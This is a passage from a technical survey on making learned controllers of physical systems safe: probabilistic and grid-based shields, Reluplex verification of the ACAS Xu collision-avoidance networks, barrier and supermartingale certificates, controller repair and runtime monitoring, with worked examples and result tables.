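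Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the failure probability and allow every policy that stays within it. For example, suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal exit only in the left room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that allows both policies must allow the fatal exit in both rooms, because its decision depends only on the room the robot is in. It therefore also allows a policy that takes the fatal exit in whichever room the robot starts, which fails with probability 1.

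The shield builds up permissions gradually, starting with only the safest actions. For each action the learner has proposed after a particular history, the shield calculates the highest failure probability that any policy could reach if that action were also allowed. It adds the permission only if this probability stays within the limit. The shield can add permissions during operation, but only between episodes, because changes in the middle of an episode can break the guarantee.

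In the corridor, with a limit of 10%, this shield allowed 20% of the greedy controller's actions instead of 2%. In a power-management task with a limit of 5%, the controller failed in 47.9% of runs with a variant of the δ-shield, the same rate as without a shield. The new shield kept failures to 4.7% and still allowed 84% of the actions. It answered at least 700 queries per second, but it needs a lot of data, up to about 40,000 construction steps in most of these small models. The guarantee also requires the true transition probabilities.

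### Shields for continuous plants

Brorholt and colleagues build shields for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball that a controller must keep in play by hitting it. They divide the ball's heights and speeds into a fine grid of cells and solve a safety game on the cells. An action is safe in a cell only if every cell it can lead to is safe.

Computing exactly which cells an action can reach is often impossible, so the program simulates the action from a few evenly spaced starting points in each cell and records where they end up. With 16 points per cell and 3.6 million cells, the simulations took 19 minutes. JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set of cells guaranteed to include every reachable cell, took 41 hours on the same grid.

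The faster method does not prove safety, because its sample may miss a cell that the plant can reach. A coarser grid with four points per cell produced a shield that let the ball stop bouncing. The researchers tested the other shields with controllers that act at random, since a trained controller rarely picks an action that the shield has to block. On three further plants, including an industrial oil pump and a voltage converter, a million runs produced no violations, so the probability of a safe run is above 99.9995% with 99% confidence. Penalties without a shield reduced violations but did not guarantee safety.

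Like Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, this method needs too many cells when a plant has many variables, so later work aims to reduce the computing resources that shields need. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) transforms the state space before synthesis, and *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automatically produces compact shields.

### When the model is wrong

A shield built from a wrong abstraction can allow an unsafe action. Suppose the abstraction assumes that the tank's inflow is at most 2 litres per second, but it can reach 3. The shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level could be 102 litres.

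In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield stops protecting the plant once the plant departs from the abstraction. Their game counts any such departure as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in plants that match the abstraction. Every action then leads to a win, so the shield allows them all. The remedy is again a monitor that switches to a backup controller when the plant departs from the abstraction. Simplex architectures, which Heck and colleagues describe as a counterpart to shields, have a fail-safe mechanism of this kind.

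Wider bounds prevent some mismatches but slightly restrict the learner. If the model allows an inflow of 3 litres per second, the highest level at which the valve may open drops from 93 to 90 litres.

Other methods update the model from data. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) offers a framework for adapting the shield, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the decision process. According to Heck and colleagues, their own shields could use an adapted model and remain provably safe only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

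### Controllers for plants not yet seen

Even a correct abstraction covers only one plant or a limited range of them, so a new floor plan usually requires solving the game again. A universal safety controller avoids this by attaching to each possible output a condition, called a prophecy, that the plant's future behaviour must meet for that output to be safe. In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) learn these conditions from small example plants.

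In the introductory example, a controller assigns tasks to two processors and must never give a task to a busy one. The tool UCLearn learned from a single example plant the obvious condition that a processor may be assigned a task only if it isn't busy. UCLearn's conditions are short, readable formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which can express what holds on every possible path or on some path. It finds them with a constraint-solving method rather than a neural network.

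For a new plant, UCLearn checks the conditions state by state, assembles a controller, and verifies it against the specification. If verification fails, the tool solves the game for that plant and learns new conditions, as happened with a plant that signalled "busy" only after an overload. Because UCLearn verifies each controller, a wrong condition only adds time.

On robot grids, conditions learned from one 2 × 2 grid made synthesis more than ten times faster than two other methods. On a request-handling benchmark, UCLearn was up to eight times faster than standard synthesis. These speedups depend on new plants resembling the examples. UCLearn keeps only the first permitted output in each state, so it produces a finished controller rather than a shield that leaves choices to a learner.

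### Goals that blocking cannot enforce

Blocking works for safety requirements because a single action can make a violation unavoidable. A liveness requirement such as "keep returning to the charger" has no such action, because the robot can always postpone charging by one more step. A shield that blocks only such actions therefore never intervenes to enforce a liveness requirement.

Wen and colleagues show that adding rewards makes this problem worse. If a robot must eventually charge but earns more by staying where it is, every policy that charges earns less than one that waits a little longer. In this case, no finite-memory policy is optimal and no maximally permissive strategy exists.

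They address this with a counter that limits the number of moves between visits. This turns the liveness requirement into a safety requirement, much as bounded synthesis does, so a shield can enforce it. They tried several limits on a 3 × 3 grid, where a robot had to avoid another robot and keep visiting one of two cells. The reward could not exceed 10.

| Counter limit | Learned reward | Learning time |
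|---|---|---|
| No counter, memoryless permissive strategy | 5.74 | 10 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

A higher limit gives the learner more freedom but also more states to explore. Most of the improvement came with the smallest counter, and going from 10 to 20 took more than six times as long for a gain of 0.4. If the limit is too low, there may be no strategy that meets it. Where the application has a real deadline, such as one set by the capacity of the robot's battery, the builder can derive the limit from that.

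## Proving properties of the trained network

A shield has to run for as long as its controller does. If a builder can prove that the network always acts acceptably, the network needs no shield. The proof has to cover every input the network could receive, and there are infinitely many if the inputs are continuous.

### A collision-avoidance table in 45 networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was an early test case. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process with uncertain observations and stored the solution in a table. For each situation, the table scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The best advisory has the lowest score, so the scores work like Q-values with the sign reversed.

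The table took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give a wrong advisory at some input between the tested ones.

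*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) takes a condition on a network's inputs and a condition on its outputs, then searches exhaustively for an input that meets the first but produces an output that violates the second. Finding one shows that the property is false, while proving that none exists shows that it holds for every input that meets the input condition.

The hidden units are ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. If we fix which units have positive inputs, the network becomes a linear function, and the simplex algorithm for linear constraints can determine whether the property holds. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by letting a unit's input and output violate the ReLU equation temporarily and correcting them later.

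Reluplex can check whether a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) gives an output of at least 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1. It starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. The first unit must then output 0.5, which is inconsistent with its input of 0, so the program raises both that input and x to 0.5. The second unit now has input −0.5 and output 0, which is consistent, so the search ends without trying any cases separately. In the experiments, the program split a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

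| Property | Networks proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
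| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three other consistency checks, on one network each, also succeeded. The 41 proofs in the top row took about 110 hours in total.

The 35 refutations turned out to be harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which the engineers decided was acceptable, so the property was at fault. The single refutation in the bottom row exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

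Reluplex computes with rounded numbers, so rounding errors could make these proofs wrong. Katz and colleagues limited the error but state that this does not guarantee soundness. Work on the method continues, for example in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks.

### From the network to the plant

Every property in the table concerns a single advisory. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

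The difference matters even for a simple plant. Suppose a cart stands x metres from a charging point, at most 10, and a network outputs how far it should drive in the next step. A verifier proves that for every x from 1 to 10, the output is between 0.4x and 0.6x. If the cart drives that distance towards the charger, each step that starts in this range shrinks the remaining distance by at least 40%. If the motor is wired backwards, the proof about the network is still correct, but the cart drives away from the charger.

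A verifier can include the plant by joining one copy of the network per time step into a single large network and checking the result. With a 40-unit controller, 50 steps already give 2,000 units. The method also can't fully cover a requirement without a deadline, because there is no last step at which to stop copying.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate is a function V that gives each state a number. It reduces a proof about the whole run to a condition on one step, from a state x to the state x′ that follows it under the controller.

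A barrier certificate proves safety. For some threshold β, it satisfies three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state.
- V(x) > β in every unsafe state.
- If V(x) ≤ β, then V(x′) ≤ β.

The run starts at or below the threshold and no step can cross it, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. This is a numerical form of the invariants that safety proofs use.

A Lyapunov certificate proves that the system approaches its goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. To guarantee that the system reaches the goal, the proof must show that the value falls by at least some fixed amount at each step, because a value that falls by ever smaller amounts may never reach zero.

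Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a combined version for tasks that require reaching a goal and avoiding unsafe states. V must be at most β in every starting state and at least α in every unsafe state, with α > β. From any state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, it must fall by at least ε:

V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε

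If V also has a lower limit, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the run must reach the goal.

For the cart, V(x) = x works. Let the goal be any distance up to 1 metre, and let the cart fall off a platform at 11 metres. Then β = 10 and α = 11, and ε = 0.4 because the cart drives at least 0.4 metres per step while x is above 1. The cart reaches the goal in at most (10 − 1)/0.4 = 22.5 steps, which rounds up to 23. Five steps are always enough, but the certificate gives a larger bound because it uses the smallest decrease in V for every step.

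Checking these conditions requires one copy of the controller and two copies of the certificate, one for x and one for x′, no matter how long the task lasts.

### Certificates for random plants

When the plant behaves randomly, V can rise on some steps even under a good controller, so the conditions concern its average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compare several sets of conditions for such plants. Slightly simplified, those for an additive reach-avoid supermartingale are:

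1. V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
3. V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state, for some λ > 1.
4. In every other state outside the target, the expected value of V(x′) is at most V(x) − ε.

The system then reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. To see why, suppose it fails with probability q. V is at least λ after a failure and never negative, so its average at the end is at least qλ. That average started at 1 or less and cannot have risen, so q is at most 1/λ. The system also can't run forever without reaching the target or an unsafe state, because the average falls by at least ε per step and can't go below zero.

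Suppose a robot stands on a line of cells numbered 0 to 6, with the target at 0 and a cliff at 6. It starts at cell 2. Each step takes it one cell towards the target with probability 0.75 and one cell towards the cliff with probability 0.25. Try V(x) = 2ˣ/4:

| Cell | 0 (target) | 1 | 2 (start) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (cliff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Expected V after one step | – | 0.4375 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 | – |

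The expected value falls by one eighth in every cell between the target and the cliff. The smallest fall is at cell 1, so ε = 0.0625. At the cliff, λ = 16, so the certified probability is 1 − 1/16, or 93.75%. The true probability is 98.9%. Replacing 2 with 2.9 makes the function steeper and raises the certified probability to 98.6%, which is closer to the true one.

The proof depends on the slip probability in the model. The certificate remains valid as long as the true probability is below one third. If it is 0.4, condition 4 fails and the robot succeeds 88% of the time, which is below the certified rate.

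It also depends on the system staying where V is defined. If the robot could slip two cells at once, it might land on cell 7, which the certificate doesn't cover. Cao and colleagues point out that many systems can leave any bounded region. The remedy is to require V to be at least λ outside the region as well, so leaving it counts as a failure.

V can be a polynomial instead of a neural network. Cao and colleagues used a degree-12 polynomial to prove a success probability of 0.90 in about six seconds on a two-variable predator-prey model. Networks with two small hidden layers produced no valid certificate within the ten training rounds allowed. A builder whose plant has polynomial equations should therefore try a polynomial certificate before training a network.

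### The learner–verifier loop

Training on samples makes the conditions hold at the sampled states, and a verifier has to check the rest. The usual procedure alternates between the two:

1. Train a controller with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train the certificate and the controller together until no sampled state violates the conditions.
3. Have a verifier search all states for a violation.
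4. If it finds one, add that state's neighbourhood to the training data and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In step 2, the loss measures how far each sampled state is from meeting a condition. If V should fall by 0.1 but falls by only 0.04, the state contributes 0.06. A state that meets the condition contributes nothing.

Mandal and colleagues applied the loop to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state consists of two position and two velocity coordinates, and the speed limit gets stricter as the craft approaches. Controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had docked in all 4,000 simulated runs per design, but how often they kept to the speed limit varied erratically with network size. They did so in 30% of runs with two layers of 16 units, 5% with two layers of 32 and 100% with two layers of 64.

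For the proofs, they chose a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30. Even with networks this small, the standard method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, each lasting up to 12 hours. That success was for the smallest starting region, a square extending 1 metre from the centre in each direction.

They fixed the certificate's values by hand inside the goal and the unsafe region, so the network only had to learn the values in between. This extended the proofs to squares reaching 3 metres. They also chained certificates, with one controller guiding the craft from a small region to the dock, another guiding it from a larger region into the small one, and so on. A chain of five covered a square reaching 11 metres, in a little over 5.7 hours.

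This proves both safety and docking for every start in that square, within the model of orbital motion and at the modelled time steps. However, the proven limit on docking time is too loose to be useful. V had to fall by at least ε = 10⁻⁷ per step, so if V has a range of 11 units, the limit is 110 million steps, whereas most of the controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps in simulation.

### Training until the loss is a proof

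In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) eliminate the separate verifier. They divide the state space into cells and compute bounds on V that hold throughout each cell. The loss sums the worst possible violations over all cells. When it reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so the certificate is valid.

The limits come from interval arithmetic, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For example, max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2) equals 1 for every x between 2 and 3. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic, which treats them as independent, gives a range of 0 to 2 for the difference. Halving the cell narrows this range to 0.5 to 1.5 on each half. The program therefore splits the cells with the largest apparent violations, and it merges neighbours that satisfy the conditions comfortably.

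They tested the method on plants that move continuously under random noise, with a required success probability of 0.95, which means λ = 20.

| Plant | State variables | What the program trained | Time | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Certificate | 7 minutes | 9,227 |
| Standard random process | 2 | Certificate | 14 seconds | 607 |
| Same process | 3 | Certificate | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
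| Same process | 4 | Certificate | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| Same process | 5 | Certificate | 32 hours | 342,208 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Controller and certificate | 5 minutes | 3,944 |
| Chaotic Lorenz system | 3 | Controller and certificate | 3.9 hours | 68,502 |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Controller and certificate | 23 hours | 167,411 |

An earlier method that trains the controller first and checks it afterwards ran out of memory at three variables. The jointly trained controllers succeeded in every simulated run, so 0.95 is probably well below their true success rate. But adding a fifth variable multiplied the time by 27, and a sixth would presumably take weeks.

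For larger plants, Kong and colleagues check the conditions only at random states. They train the network as usual, then adjust its last layer so that the conditions hold at every sampled state and λ is as large as possible. With a million samples, this took 94 seconds for a plant with ten state variables, and they reported a success probability of 0.999994.

That figure is a much weaker result than 0.95, though it looks better. Under the theorem, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold everywhere except in a set that makes up at most 0.013% of the sampled space. The success probability follows only if they also hold inside that set, which nobody has checked. The set could also be wide. In ten dimensions, a cube with 0.013% of the volume has sides 41% as long as those of the whole space, so a plant could pass through it on many of its runs.

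Some large plants, such as a platoon of vehicles, consist of many similar parts. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle or robot its own certificate, which takes into account only its neighbours. They can then transfer controllers and certificates from a small group to a larger one with the same local structure.

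### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, the controller may still be almost entirely sound. Retraining it can introduce new faults elsewhere. Blocking the last action before the violation is often too late, as when a car is already going too fast to stop.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the decisions responsible for unsafe behavior. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one action per cell. The controllers in the paper are networks trained by gradient descent and then converted exactly into Boolean circuits.

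1. Enclose the starting states in boxes, and compute new boxes that contain every state the plant could reach by the next step.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, look for other actions from that box that keep the plant safe.
3. If there are none, go back one step and look for an earlier change.
4. When every failure has a remedy, choose one action per cell so that all the remedies work together, staying close to the original controller.
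5. Continue from the earliest step that the changes affect.

ReachECO works backwards from failures, which resembles computing a winning region, but it does so only for the parts of the plant that the controller can visit.

Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair five cruise controllers that had to avoid hitting the car in front. When given only the definition of a collision and full braking as the alternative action, ReachECO took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in about 13% of cells. When also given the states from which a collision was unavoidable, it took 2 seconds, changed 8% of cells, and raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining the same kind of controller on the verifier's counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 97%.

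In another task, a car controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Either the simulations had missed a rare failure, or the boxes contained states that the real car can't reach. ReachECO removed the possible violation in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and in both cases the repaired controller has a proof that the original lacked.

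The guarantee for a repaired controller covers safety but not whether the controller reaches a goal. If the boxes stop spreading to new states, as they did in all the cruise-control runs, the guarantee holds for all time. Otherwise it holds only for the number of steps the builder chose to analyze. ReachECO may also return "unknown", which leaves the builder with no guarantee. The controller may still be safe in that case, because the boxes overestimate the set of states the plant can reach. The experiments covered only plants with few state variables.

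### Checking the certificate during operation

When a property is proved over the whole state space, most of the work goes into states that the plant will never visit. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead use a monitor that checks a barrier certificate while the plant runs. At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the plant could reach within a short time, whatever the controller does, and verifies the certificate only there. If the check fails, the monitor raises a warning, and a fail-safe can take over.

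They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite with six state variables that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Verifying a certificate with 4 layers of 8 units in advance took 253 seconds, and verifying one with 8 layers of 16 units had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. For the larger certificate, it found violations in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead.

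The builder gives up any guarantee about the whole run. As long as the monitor raises no warning, the certificate's conditions hold for the next few seconds, provided that the predicted region is correct and each check finishes before the next observation. After a warning, safety depends on whether the fail-safe can act in time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may be too late if the plant is close to the edge of the certified region.

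This monitor still needs a model to predict where the plant can go. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the certificate was valid for the model but the real plant behaves differently. The certificate's conditions constrain V only on average, so a single rise in V does not prove a violation, and its monitor has to collect evidence over many steps.

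The monitor does so by placing imaginary bets. In the paper's example, a robot moves towards its target in steps of 0.01 and, according to the model, slips backwards a quarter of the time. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. With a stake of 0.4, each slip multiplies its wealth by 1.3 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.9. If the model is right, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1, so the monitor's wealth doesn't grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20, and the probability of this ever happening when the model is right is at most 1/20. If the robot really slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 38 steps. If it slips 30% of the time, this typically takes about 600 steps.

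The 5% limit applies to false alarms over the whole period of operation, however long it lasts. Missed violations have no such limit, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the certified probability still holds. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened one controller's output by 20%, every version of the monitor detected the change in all 50 runs, but the best version detected a 5% weakening in 19.

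The monitor can more easily find violations that occur only in certain states if it bases its stakes on what happened in nearby states. In a simulated building that lost 12% of its heating, this version raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations, while a version that weighted all past observations equally never did. An alarm means the proof probably no longer applies to the plant, so a backup controller should take over.
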